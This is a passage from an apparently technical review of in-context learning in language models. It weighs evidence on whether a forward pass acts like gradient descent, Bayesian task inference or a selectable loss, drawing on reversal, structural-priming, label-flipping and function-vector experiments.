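The language-model loss helps explain this. Training on a name followed by a description makes the description more likely after the name, but nothing in the loss rewards producing the name after the description. When the text is in the prompt, the model can use attention to find the description and retrieve the name next to it. More passes over the same data would not obviously help, so this failure, unlike the low accuracy in Shen and colleagues' experiment, is hard to attribute to too few gradient steps.

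The gap was smaller in the other tests. Lampinen and colleagues made up comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon") and syllogisms about them, and in-context learning did better than fine-tuning on both. They also wrote 2,200 short documents about 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words for all the nouns, verbs and adjectives. Fine-tuned models got some reversals right on these, perhaps because other facts in the documents supported the same conclusions. When the only fact the documents stated about a category was its parent category, models had trouble inferring the rest with either method.

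The researchers largely closed the gap by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions from the documents, then fine-tuning on these as well. The fine-tuned model often did better than in-context learning. So gradient steps on the language-model loss can teach a model the reversed facts if the reversed sentences are in the data. A forward pass that first worked out such conclusions and then took gradient steps on them would pass the reversal test, but its training data would no longer be the plain text of the prompt.

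In-context learning doesn't always generalize better than fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, using artificial languages whose grammars generate strings of digits or other tokens. Fine-tuning minimized the language-model loss on every token in the example strings, so this experiment tests the hypothesis more directly than Shen and colleagues' did. For in-context learning, the researchers put the strings in the prompt with separators between them and no instruction.

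The test of whether a model had learned a language was whether it gave lower loss to new grammatical strings than to strings with one token added, deleted or replaced. A score of 0.5 means the model can't tell them apart, and 1 means it always can. After fine-tuning on 512 examples, every model scored above 0.99. In context, with at most 32 examples, the averages for the model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods had the same number of examples. On related languages with slightly different rules, the two methods did about equally well.

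Ghosh and colleagues also measured whether the same strings were hard for both methods. The losses were positively correlated, though always below 0.8, and the correlation tended to fall as the number of examples grew. We'd expect some correlation even if the two methods learned differently, because both copies start from the same model and may assign low probability to the same tokens. The fall is more informative, because if context acted like fine-tuning on the same strings, we'd expect the two copies to remain similar as they learned more.

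In-context learning also depended more than fine-tuning did on which tokens made up the language. It did worst with tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining, even when the grammar was the same. Fine-tuning can adjust the weights that process such tokens, but a forward pass must use the representations the model already has. This would limit an inner optimizer as much as any other mechanism.

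### Other optimizers and simpler classifiers

Even if a forward pass takes gradient steps, it could hardly take the same ones as fine-tuning. When a model reads a prompt, each layer's computation depends only on earlier layers. In fine-tuning, a layer's gradient also depends on later layers, because they determine how a change in that layer affects the loss. Deutch and colleagues call this difference layer causality.

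They designed a variant of gradient descent without this problem. It converts each layer's output into next-token probabilities, as though that layer were the last one. This works reasonably well because a transformer's middle layers often contain a rough prediction, as nostalgebraist and others had observed in 2020. The method then updates each layer with a gradient step to improve that layer's own prediction of the next token, before moving on to the following token. This is close to what the hypothesis would require of a forward pass, since each layer lowers the language-model loss using only information available to it.

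The variant matched in-context learning better than ordinary fine-tuning did. Average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for changes in attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for changes in attention scores. These similarities are still low, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the improvement came from something incidental, such as the larger gradients in their variant. They also had not tuned its step size. I think the result is a reason to test more such variants, but I don't count it as support for this one.

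Shen and colleagues tried to test the version of the hypothesis in which the inner model is small by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer, in the middle of the network or near the end. The outputs still didn't match those of in-context learning. But they couldn't search every subset of weights, and an inner model need not consist of weights, as von Oswald and colleagues' regression networks show.

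*The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) compares in-context learning with separate, simpler classifiers given the same demonstrations, rather than with fine-tuning the language model. One classifier, logistic regression, fits its weights to the demonstrations by minimizing cross-entropy. The other, k-nearest neighbors, fits nothing and returns the most common label among the demonstrations. The comparison covers GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-7B-Chat on six text classification datasets. For each test case, the demonstrations were the 1, 10, 20 or 30 most similar training examples.

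On AGNews, the language models and the classifiers were all about 88% accurate with ten examples. GPT-4o-mini and the nearest-neighbor classifier mostly chose the same labels, with an agreement of 0.87 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a dataset of film reviews, GPT-4o-mini was 92% accurate and the classifiers only about 72%, and agreement fell to 0.44. Agreement was higher on datasets where people judged the examples more relevant to the test case. Narnoli and Surdeanu suggest that language models fall back on what they learned in training when the examples help little.

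On average, the language models' predictions agreed slightly more with nearest neighbors than with logistic regression, which the researchers take as evidence that attention works more like nearest neighbors. This is weak evidence against gradient descent. The researchers acknowledge that logistic regression is a linear classifier and that a nonlinear one might have matched better. If most of the relevant examples share a label, almost any method will predict that label. And since a single gradient step can also be described as kernel smoothing, a method that resembles nearest neighbors could still be taking a gradient step.

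All these comparisons involve a particular optimizer, loss and set of weights. If a language model used Newton's method to minimize squared error between keys and values, as some networks in earlier sections approximately do, it could fail every comparison with fine-tuning and still have a fixed inner loss. The reversal results are strong evidence against the idea that a prompt acts as training text for the whole model, but they don't show whether the model optimizes something else.

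### The inverse frequency effect

Any learner that adjusts itself in proportion to its errors should change more after an unexpected example than after an expected one, so the role of surprise can be tested without choosing a particular optimizer. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024) looked for this pattern in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, using a method from psycholinguistics.

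English has two ways to describe a transfer. In the double-object form, someone "gave the judge a book", and in the prepositional form, someone "gave a book to the judge". After people encounter one form, they become more likely to use it, even with a different verb, which psychologists call structural priming. Priming is stronger when the form is unusual for the verb, and this is called the inverse frequency effect. For example, "give" is more common in the double-object form, so reading "give" in the prepositional form increases later use of the prepositional form more than reading a verb that usually appears in that form.

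Some psychologists think priming happens because a recently used structure stays active in memory for a while. That alone wouldn't make unusual combinations more effective primes. Others think people constantly predict what they will hear and adjust their expectations in proportion to the error, which would explain this inverse frequency effect. Zhou and colleagues assume that the second explanation is right and that only error-driven learning can produce the effect. They argue that if a language model shows the effect in context, it must be computing an error signal in its forward pass.

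They used 22 verbs that allow both forms. They paired each first sentence, the prime, with 50 target sentences that shared no content words with it. Since each sentence could take either form, there were four versions of each pair, for a total of 92,400 pairs. A second dataset of the same size replaced the recipients with pronouns, as in "gave him a book". For each model, the researchers first measured every verb's preference for the prepositional form:

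preference = P(prepositional) / [P(prepositional) + P(double-object)]

They averaged this over sentences with that verb, then measured the same preference in the target sentences after each prime. The inverse frequency effect predicts a negative slope for both kinds of prime, with the preference in the targets falling as the prime verb's own preference rises. A verb that usually takes the prepositional form makes a double-object prime more surprising, so the prime pushes the model further toward double objects. The same verb makes a prepositional prime less surprising, so the prime pushes the model less toward the prepositional form.

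As a check, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on one prime at a time for ten passes, then tested it on the targets. Both slopes were negative, though only the one for double-object primes was clearly different from zero. They then tested in-context learning by placing the prime directly before the target. The table gives the slopes for sentences with pronouns. Slopes in bold have a 95% confidence interval entirely below zero.

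| Model | After a prepositional prime | After a double-object prime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.011 | −0.007 |
| GPT-2 medium | −0.013 | −0.026 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.011 | −0.037 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.020 | **−0.086** |
| Llama 2 7B chat | −0.012 | **−0.095** |
| Llama 2 13B | **−0.059** | **−0.099** |
| GPT-3 (davinci-002) | **−0.078** | **−0.078** |

A slope of −0.078 means that the preference for the prepositional form in the target would be 7.8 percentage points lower after a verb that always takes that form than after one that never does. All the models showed ordinary priming, but the GPT-2 models showed no clear inverse frequency effect. The effect appeared in the Llama models and was most consistent in Llama 2 13B and GPT-3. Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning becomes more like error-driven learning as models grow.

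The evidence that the effect grows with model size is mixed. The slopes after prepositional primes become steeper in the larger models, but those after double-object primes hardly change from Llama 2 7B upward. For sentences without pronouns, every interval includes zero. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because sentences with pronouns are more common in training text.

The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-2 small, the smallest model they tested. It showed the effect after fine-tuning but not in context, so in that model, reading a sentence did not act like taking gradient steps on it. We don't know how the larger models would compare.

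### An error signal in steering vectors

In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) looked for the error signal inside three Llama models. They gave a model several sentences (primes) with the same verb in the same form and recorded the activations at the verb in the last one. They averaged these activations over ten prompts to get a steering vector and added it to the activations at the verb of a new sentence with no primes before it. If the vector contains what the model learned from the primes, adding it should have the same effect as including the primes in the prompt.

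Vectors from about layer 15 onward, out of 40 in Llama 2 13B, did produce ordinary priming. The researchers then found a direction in these vectors that corresponds to the verb's preference. Changing a verb's preference from b to 1 − b along this direction reversed the relation between preference and the size of the priming. Giving all the verbs the same preference largely removed the differences in priming between them. This shows that the information about preference affects the model's behavior, whereas a successful probe would only show that the information is present.

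But the unedited vectors produced the opposite of the inverse frequency effect. Vectors from verbs that preferred the prepositional form pushed the model further toward that form. This may be because the researchers recorded the vectors at the verb, where the model represents that verb's preference.

They also looked for an error signal, defined as the verb's preference minus 1 after a prepositional prime and minus 0 after a double-object prime. For example, a verb with a preference of 0.2 has an error of −0.8 after a prepositional prime and 0.2 after a double-object prime. Editing this quantity in the vectors, again from about layer 15, shifted the model's choices in the way expected of an error-driven learner. The components of the error signal are therefore available, but simply adding the vector doesn't make the model use them this way.

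The result is hard to interpret because the error, as defined, depends largely on the prime's form. Editing the error therefore partly changes the form that the vector represents, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that vectors recorded at another position might capture the missing effect. Their results don't contradict the inverse frequency effect in full prompts, but the researchers didn't find a gradient step that could explain it.

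### Surprise without gradient descent

The argument from the inverse frequency effect to gradient descent has a gap, because other kinds of learners also change more when surprised. Consider a Bayesian learner that estimates the probability of an event by combining its prior belief with what it observes. Suppose the prior counts for as much as 9 observations. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.10 and the event occurs, its new estimate is

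(9 × 0.10 + 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.19

If the estimate starts at 0.90, it rises only to (8.1 + 1)/10 = 0.91. The rare event changes the estimate by 0.09 and the common one by 0.01, even though the learner is only counting events.

A gradient step on the language-model loss gives almost the same numbers. With a step size of 1 on the score of the event, a probability of 0.10 rises to 0.21 and one of 0.90 rises to 0.91. We can even write the Bayesian update as an error multiplied by a rate:

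new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (1 − old estimate)

This is also a gradient step on squared error with a step size of 0.1. So the Bayesian learner is error-driven if "error-driven" means only that surprise increases the size of the update. Zhou and colleagues describe gradient descent as just one kind of error-driven learning, and their results can't show that language models use that kind.

The two learners differ more when the prior is stronger. If the prior counts as 99 observations, the rare event raises the Bayesian estimate only from 0.10 to 0.109. The gradient step on the score still raises it to 0.21, unless the step size also shrinks with experience. The inverse frequency effect depends on the probability the model assigns to a form, not on the amount of evidence behind it, so the effect doesn't distinguish the two learners.

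In the priming experiments, the prime and target have different verbs, so the model must carry something over from one verb to another. A Bayesian learner could do this by inferring what kind of text it is reading. Suppose there are two equally common kinds, one that favors the prepositional form and one that favors double objects. A verb like "give" might take the prepositional form 30% of the time in the first kind and 5% in the second. Seeing "give" in that form makes the first kind six times as likely as the second, which raises its probability from 50% to 86%. For a verb that takes the prepositional form 95% of the time in the first kind and 75% in the second, the same observation raises the probability to only 56%. The more surprising sentence is stronger evidence about the kind of text, so it has a larger effect on the learner's prediction for the next sentence, even if that sentence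 has a different verb.

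## Can a model infer the task without optimizing anything?

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that language models infer a task from demonstrations in the same way they infer what kind of text they are reading. A document usually keeps to one subject and format. A short biography tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that recognizes a biography from its first sentence will predict the rest better, so next-token training rewards this recognition. If a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian and then names Marie Curie, GPT-3 continues with "Polish" because, on this account, it has recognized what the demonstrations have in common.

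### Two candidate tasks

The model's prediction is an average over the tasks it knows:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | task, prompt) · p(task | prompt)

The second factor is the probability the model assigns to each task given the prompt. Bayes' rule gives this probability by multiplying the task's frequency in training by the probability of the prompt under that task, then rescaling the results to sum to 1 across all tasks.

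Suppose a model knows two equally common tasks, naming a country's capital and naming its largest city. Text contains mistakes, so under either task the right city follows with probability 0.9 and the other city with probability 0.1. The prompt ends with "Turkey →". Turkey's capital is Ankara, and its largest city is Istanbul.

| Demonstrations | Belief in the capital task | Probability of "Ankara" |
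|---|---|---|
| France → Paris | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, plus Australia → Canberra | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| The same, plus Nigeria → Abuja | 0.99 | 0.89 |

Paris is both the capital and the largest city, so the first demonstration doesn't change the odds between the two tasks. Canberra is nine times as probable under the capital task as under the largest-city task, so it moves the odds from 1:1 to 9:1. The predicted probability is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

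In this calculation the model infers a mapping from countries to cities that it already had. It doesn't fit a predictor to the demonstrations or search for the best answer by some criterion. The only loss involved is the language-model loss during training, which favors this kind of averaging because no other prediction has a lower expected loss when the task is uncertain.

The account concerns what a model predicts but doesn't specify how its layers compute the prediction. Ridge regression can give the Bayesian average, so a network could even compute that average by taking gradient steps.

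Prompts also contain transitions that are rare in ordinary documents, such as "German" followed by "Mahatma Gandhi" in a list of biographical facts. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the task if each demonstration provides more information about it than these transitions obscure. Under this condition, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible one as the number of demonstrations grows. The proof assumes that the prompt's task is in the training distribution and that documents come from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random from token to token and determines which tokens are likely.

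To test the theory, they generated 1,000 documents from five such models, about 10 million tokens in all, and trained small networks on them. With 64 demonstrations, a 4-layer transformer was 60% accurate and a 16-layer one 85%. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network with no attention, reached 96%. So this sort of in-context learning doesn't depend on attention, and a gradient step built out of attention can't be the general explanation for it. Extra demonstrations didn't help when all the training documents came from a single hidden Markov model, or when the prompts came from five models not used in training.

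### Inferring a mapping and inferring an objective

A mapping gives an output for each input. An objective ranks possible outputs, so a model that infers one must still find the highest-ranked output. Suppose each demonstration pairs a list of numbers with its median. A model might infer the mapping "take the middle number", or it might infer that the output should minimize the total absolute distance to the numbers in the list, and then find that output. For the list 1, 2 and 9, both methods give 2.

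When the criterion has no familiar procedure, a model that has an objective and a way of minimizing it can give different answers from one that only selects among known mappings. For example, if overestimates count three times as much as underestimates, the best single guess for the same list is 1. The first model could find this answer, but the second would need to have learned a mapping that fits, such as taking a value a quarter of the way up the list.

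A latent task can include an objective when the text comes from an author who wants something. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) describes how an author with beliefs and desires forms an intention and puts it into words. Knowing what the author wants makes the next words easier to predict. Andreas argues that language models therefore sometimes infer partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write.

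Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of propositions, a third believe another, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Andreas trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles of ten propositions each that did not identify their authors. At the fifth token of an article, a linear probe on the network's activations predicted the author's type with 98% accuracy.

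That is about as well as anyone could do, if the two sets are equally large and don't overlap. An author who believes both sets will draw the first five propositions from a single set one time in 16, and will then look like an author who believes only that set. Such authors write a third of the articles, so an ideal reader would misjudge one article in 48, or about 2%. When Andreas started the network from the average state for one type of author, 89% of the time it produced propositions that this type believes. But these authors differ only in their beliefs and have no goals.

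Andreas describes a network that Radford and colleagues trained on 82 million Amazon reviews in 2017. One of its neurons predicted whether a review was positive with 92% accuracy, and fixing that neuron's value controlled the sentiment of the text the network generated. His example for goals is TruthfulQA, a set of questions whose most common answers on the internet are wrong. With a standard prompt, a language model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts gave information about the test questions.

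These prompts changed which answers the model favored, as an inferred goal would. But we would expect the same change if the model had learned one mapping from questions to answers for careful experts and another for conspiracy theorists. Even a model that represents an author's wish to be truthful need not pursue truth itself. People chose what to say when they wrote the training text, and the model can learn what people with that wish usually write.

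To predict what an author with a known goal would do in a situation unlike anything in training, the model would have to work out what serves that goal. The task-inference account would then become the inferred-objective account. Andreas is cautious about how much of this current networks can do. Planning methods often search through branching possibilities for as long as necessary, and a network of fixed depth cannot in general imitate that in one forward pass. Writing out intermediate steps lets the model do more computation.

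### Random labels

If a model only recognizes a task, the correctness of the labels in the demonstrations shouldn't matter much. But a learner that fits a predictor to the demonstrations needs correct labels, because random ones give it nothing to fit. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this on six language models with up to 175 billion weights. They used 26 datasets, mostly with 16 demonstrations per prompt, and replaced each correct label with one drawn at random from the possible labels.

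Performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still did better than with no demonstrations. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points for most of the models. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label directly.

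A post from the Stanford AI Lab explained these results with the Bayesian account. The inputs, the set of labels, the format and the pairing of inputs with labels are all evidence about the task, and random labels remove only the evidence from the pairing. A model given film reviews labeled "positive" or "negative" at random can still infer that the task is to judge sentiment, which it can already do.

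Later work showed that labels matter much more than this. *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) found that the effect of correct labels varied greatly across 17 datasets. On a scale where zero means correctness has no effect, sensitivity ranged from slightly below zero to 0.815, the value for a hate speech dataset. An average over many datasets can hide such differences.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) looked at the probabilities behind the answers in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*. Random labels almost always made predictions worse wherever the model had been doing better than guessing. For Llama 2 70B on a dataset of film reviews, the average log probability of the correct label fell by 0.51, equivalent to the probability falling from 0.90 to 0.54. The model can still choose the right label after such a fall, so accuracy may hardly change.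 Kossen and colleagues add that random labels do more harm with more demonstrations and larger models, whereas Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 demonstrations and only one model with more than 20 billion weights.

This correction removes what had looked like the best reason to think that models don't learn from the labels. It does not refute the Bayesian account, since correct labels are also evidence about the task.

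### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test because they consistently point to a different mapping. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) swapped the two labels in every demonstration, so positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". They used 32 demonstrations and scored answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the prompt would score below 50%.

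The average accuracy of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. If it had flipped every answer, it would have scored 9.7%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The PaLM versions with instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, did not fall below chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that only large models can override what they learned in training, and that instruction tuning weakens this ability.

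Further training can reverse the weakening. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training models on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels restored their ability to follow flipped labels, although the training included no flipped labels. A model's training therefore affects how much weight it gives to the labels in a prompt relative to the usual meanings of the label words. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical reason for the effect of size. Smaller models concentrate on the most important features of the data, while larger models cover more features and react more to noise in the labels.

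The division between large and small models is less sharp than it first seemed. Kossen and colleagues found that models of several sizes could learn flipped labels with better-than-chance accuracy. But their predictions stayed much less certain than with the usual labels, and adding more demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. Telling the models that the labels were flipped helped at first but then made no difference. When the labels were A and B, the models learned either assignment equally well, and did so faster than with flipped labels but more slowly than with the usual ones.

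Results for the smallest models seem to conflict. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that when small models were given flipped labels, their answers matched those labels 51.6% of the time on one dataset of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is about chance. Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) report in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* that models with about a billion weights can all learn flipped labels, but they measured improvement over a prompt without demonstrations. A model that favors the usual labels scores below chance on that prompt when flipped labels count as correct, so some of the improvement may only bring it up to chance.

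The plateau that Kossen and colleagues found is hard to reconcile with the simplest Bayesian account. Suppose a model initially assigns flipped labels a probability 10,000 times lower than normal ones, and assumes a 10% error rate in either case. Each flipped demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of flipped labels by 9. After five demonstrations, flipped labels are about six times as likely as normal ones, and after ten the model should be almost certain of them. If the model instead gives flipped labels zero initial probability, it should never follow them. The models' actual behavior fell between these two predictions. A defender of the account could reply that texts with reversed labels were probably unreliable in training too, so a well-calibrated model would remain uncertain about them.

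The order of the demonstrations poses a similar problem. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and flipped demonstrations, in different orders, and the models favored whichever kind came last. A Bayesian learner that treats demonstrations as independent draws from one task would ignore their order, although a learner that expects a text to change subject would give recent material more weight, as these models did.

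One test for Bayesian inference doesn't require knowing the model's prior over tasks. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian learner's current probability for an event equals the average probability it expects to have after the next observation. The learner in the previous section that started at 0.10 moves to 0.19 if the event occurs and to 0.09 if it doesn't, so its expected estimate is 0.10 × 0.19 + 0.90 × 0.09 = 0.10. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence from 2024 that language models violate it, from researchers who concluded that in-context learning isn't Bayesian. This counts against exact Bayesian inference over independent demonstrations, but a model could still recognize tasks in a rougher way.

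### Moving a task from one prompt to another

If a model recognizes a task, some part of its activations should represent which task it is, and copying that part into the model's activations while it processes another prompt should make it perform the same task. Researchers have found attention heads whose outputs, called function vectors, work roughly like this. The closely related term "task vector" is also common.

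Wang and colleagues looked for function vectors in six models with about a billion weights each, including transformers, models built from Mamba layers (which compress the text into a running memory), and hybrids of the two. For each task, they gave a model prompts with ten demonstrations, recorded each head's output at the last token, and averaged it over the prompts. They then inserted each head's average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. They took the heads that raised it most and added their averages to the same heads' outputs in a prompt with no demonstrations.

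Adding the vectors generally improved performance on tasks that only require retrieving a stored fact, such as naming a country's capital or currency, though it had little effect on a Mamba2 model. The effects were less consistent on tasks that require understanding a passage, such as judging sentiment or detecting hate speech, and one of the transformers did worse. Most models also relied on largely different heads for the two groups of tasks.

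The retrieval results fit task inference well. The altered prompt contains no demonstrations, so the model can't be fitting anything to them at that point. The vector seems to point to a relation already stored in the weights.

An inner optimizer could also produce a vector like this. A network that fits w to the points in a regression prompt ends up with a representation of w, and copying it into another prompt should make the network apply the same line there. Moving a vector shows that the model has summarized the task, but the summary could come from recognition or from fitting. It would be stronger evidence of recognition if vectors worked only for tasks that were common in training, and of fitting if they worked equally well for newly invented relations.

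### Tasks that were not in the training data

The main objection to task inference is that recalling known tasks cannot explain how a model learns new ones. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on tasks missing from training, but large language models often succeed. The Stanford AI Lab post mentions an experiment by Rong in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. GPT-3 is very unlikely to have seen this task before.

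To test the models on a task they could not have seen in training, Kossen and colleagues used private messages that two of them had sent each other. The models had to identify who wrote each message. The Llama 2 models all did better than chance, and the larger ones did best. A model may have learned in training that people's writing styles differ, but the labeled examples in the prompt were its only source of information about how these two people's styles differ.

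One reply is that a new task can be a combination of familiar parts. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model could learn meaning and form separately and combine them in ways it has never seen. In Rong's task, the model already knows which words name sports and which name vegetables, and it has seen text in which one set of names replaces another, so it needs to infer only the combination. This reply works less well for the private messages, because the difference between two particular people's styles is not among the parts the model already knows.

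A more general reply assumes that the model has beliefs over a continuous family of tasks instead of a list. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes transformers that match the Bayesian predictor even on classes of functions absent from their training. Linear regression illustrates the difference between a list and a continuous family. In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on prompts from a fixed set of linear functions and varied the size of the set, which they called task diversity. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) describes the two predictors that the trained networks came to resemble.

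The first considers only the functions in the training set. It averages their weights, giving each function m an importance proportional to

exp(−Σ (yᵢ − wₘ·xᵢ)² / 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The second is ridge regression, which allows for any weight. Suppose that training used only w = 1 and w = 4, and that the prompt contains the familiar points x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4. The total squared error is 5 for w = 1 and 20 for w = 4. With the noise variance that Carroll and colleagues used, 0.125, the first predictor is practically certain that w = 1, and it predicts 3 at x = 3. More points on the same line would only make it more certain. Ridge regression estimates w as 10/5.125, or about 1.95, and predicts 5.85, close to the right answer of 6.

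Both predictors are Bayesian, but their priors allow different sets of tasks. Networks trained on few functions came to resemble the first predictor, and networks trained on many came to resemble ridge regression. This fits von Oswald and colleagues' finding that a trained layer matched a gradient step only when it had been trained on enough different problems. Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sets of up to 32,768 functions and tracked them during training. With sets of intermediate size, the networks first approached ridge regression and later moved toward the training functions, which made them worse at new ones.

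### Predicting when a model recalls and when it generalizes

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain this pattern as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They call the two strategies the memorizing predictor and the generalizing predictor, and studied both in linear regression, a classification task, and a task where the network predicts the color of the next ball drawn from an urn. In the urn task, the memorizing predictor estimates which training urn the balls probably came from. The generalizing predictor counts the balls of each color and adds one to each count, so that no color has a probability of zero.

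They model a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors:

output = p · memorizing + (1 − p) · generalizing

The weight p depends on how long the network has trained, N, and on the number of tasks in training, D:

log [p / (1 − p)] = γ · N^(1−α) · ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss on the training tasks. ΔK is the extra complexity it has from storing every task. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. Early in training, when N is small, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. Evidence for the memorizing predictor builds up as training continues and can outweigh its complexity. More training tasks make memorizing more complex, which delays the switch to memorizing.

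The researchers fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' behavior, using the same values for all training lengths and numbers of tasks within a setting. The formula closely predicted the networks' outputs, including under conditions not used in the fitting. On average, it explained 97% of the variance in linear regression, had an agreement of 0.92 with the networks in classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them in the urn setting. The researchers repeated the comparison with different network widths, prompt lengths and numbers of dimensions.

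The formula also led to predictions that they could check separately. The training time before a network switches to memorizing should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks, and it did. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized more and had a smaller fitted complexity penalty.

This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to one network, because the same formula describes a network that recalls, one that generalizes and the transition between them. But the evidence is limited to settings where the researchers knew how the data arose and could write down the two plausible predictors in advance. They tested the formula on sequences from the training tasks and have not yet extended it to new tasks. Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's training text, or say how many there are.

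Wurgaft and colleagues also address the dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian. Some researchers had called the generalizing networks non-Bayesian, because the memorizing predictor is the best one for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues answer that generalizing can be the Bayesian choice for a learner that prefers simple solutions, so the answer depends on what one assumes about the learner. This argument would be weak on its own, because a suitable prior can justify almost any behavior. They avoid this problem by fixing the form of the preference for simplicity and then using it to predict behavior they had not fitted.

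Allowing for a continuous family of tasks answers the objection about new tasks, but it makes task inference less distinct from optimization. The memorizing predictor selects among known mappings. In linear regression, however, the generalizing predictor is ridge regression, so a network that resembles it could be lowering a fixed loss on each prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues compared only outputs, so their results can't show whether the network does this.

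## Can one transformer change its loss to suit the prompt?

A transformer whose weights contain several losses could use the prompt to select which of them to lower. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Transformers as Statisticians* that such transformers exist, and trained networks that behave similarly. Their work comes closest to a model that selects its objective from context, but in their constructions the weights fix both the available losses and the rule for choosing among them.

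### Gradient steps on other losses

The gradient-descent layers described earlier lower squared error because they pass along the error itself. Bai and colleagues replace the softmax in attention with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Every token also carries a copy of the current weight w. Apart from the step size, each attention head contributes

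c · ReLU(a·(w·xᵢ) + b·yᵢ + d) · xᵢ

for each demonstration, where a, b, c and d are constants in the layer's weights. One head gives a line with a single bend. Several heads together can trace the slope of many different losses. With e = w·xᵢ − yᵢ for the error, some simple cases are:

| Loss | Slope | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ReLU(e) − ReLU(−e) | 2 |
| Squared error, overestimates count double | 2·ReLU(e) − ReLU(−e) | 2 |
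| Huber loss, threshold 1 | ReLU(e + 1) − ReLU(e − 1) − 1 | 3 |

The first two rows differ in only one constant. An engineer could change it to make the network penalize overestimates twice as heavily, but a prompt can't change it.

Bai and colleagues proved that L + 1 such layers can approximate L gradient steps on any convex loss whose slope a sum of ReLUs can approximate. Because the loss is convex, the layers' small errors add up rather than compound. The slope for logistic regression is a smooth curve, so approximating it takes many heads, and halving the error takes about four times as many.

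Of the three losses in the forum post's challenge, the theorem directly covers only squared error. It doesn't directly cover absolute error because the slope of that loss jumps from −1 to 1, and a sum of ReLUs can rise very steeply but can't jump. It doesn't directly cover worst-case error because it requires the loss to be an average over demonstrations.

These layers also recompute every error from the current weight, so if we overwrote the test token's copy of the weight partway through, the remaining layers would start correcting it. The layers that von Oswald and colleagues constructed cannot do this.

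Softmax attention has a natural loss of its own. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, studied classification with labels +1 and −1. Despite the title, they use the exponential loss, which for this purpose behaves much like the logistic loss:

L(w) = (1/n) · Σ exp(−w·zᵢ), where zᵢ = yᵢ·xᵢ

The gradient of this loss, divided by the loss itself, is −Σ sᵢ·zᵢ, with

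sᵢ = exp(−w·zᵢ) / Σ exp(−w·zⱼ)

These are exactly softmax weights, so a single softmax head can take the step without approximation, whereas it could not match a gradient step on squared error. Suppose the demonstrations are x = 1 with y = 1 and x = 2 with y = −1, and the model's current weight is 0.5, which classifies the first correctly and the second incorrectly. The softmax weights are then 0.18 and 0.82, so the misclassified example dominates the step.

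Dividing the gradient by the loss makes this normalized gradient descent, which takes larger steps than plain gradient descent once the loss is small. Zhang and Cao trained a single layer to imitate one plain gradient step on the exponential loss. They proved that, with enough demonstrations per prompt, the layer learns the normalized step instead. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly to new kinds of data, its weight estimates stayed close to those of normalized gradient descent and were more accurate than those of plain gradient descent. So the architecture, and not only the training target, influenced which update the layer learned. No prompt could change the loss, because the exponential comes from the softmax.

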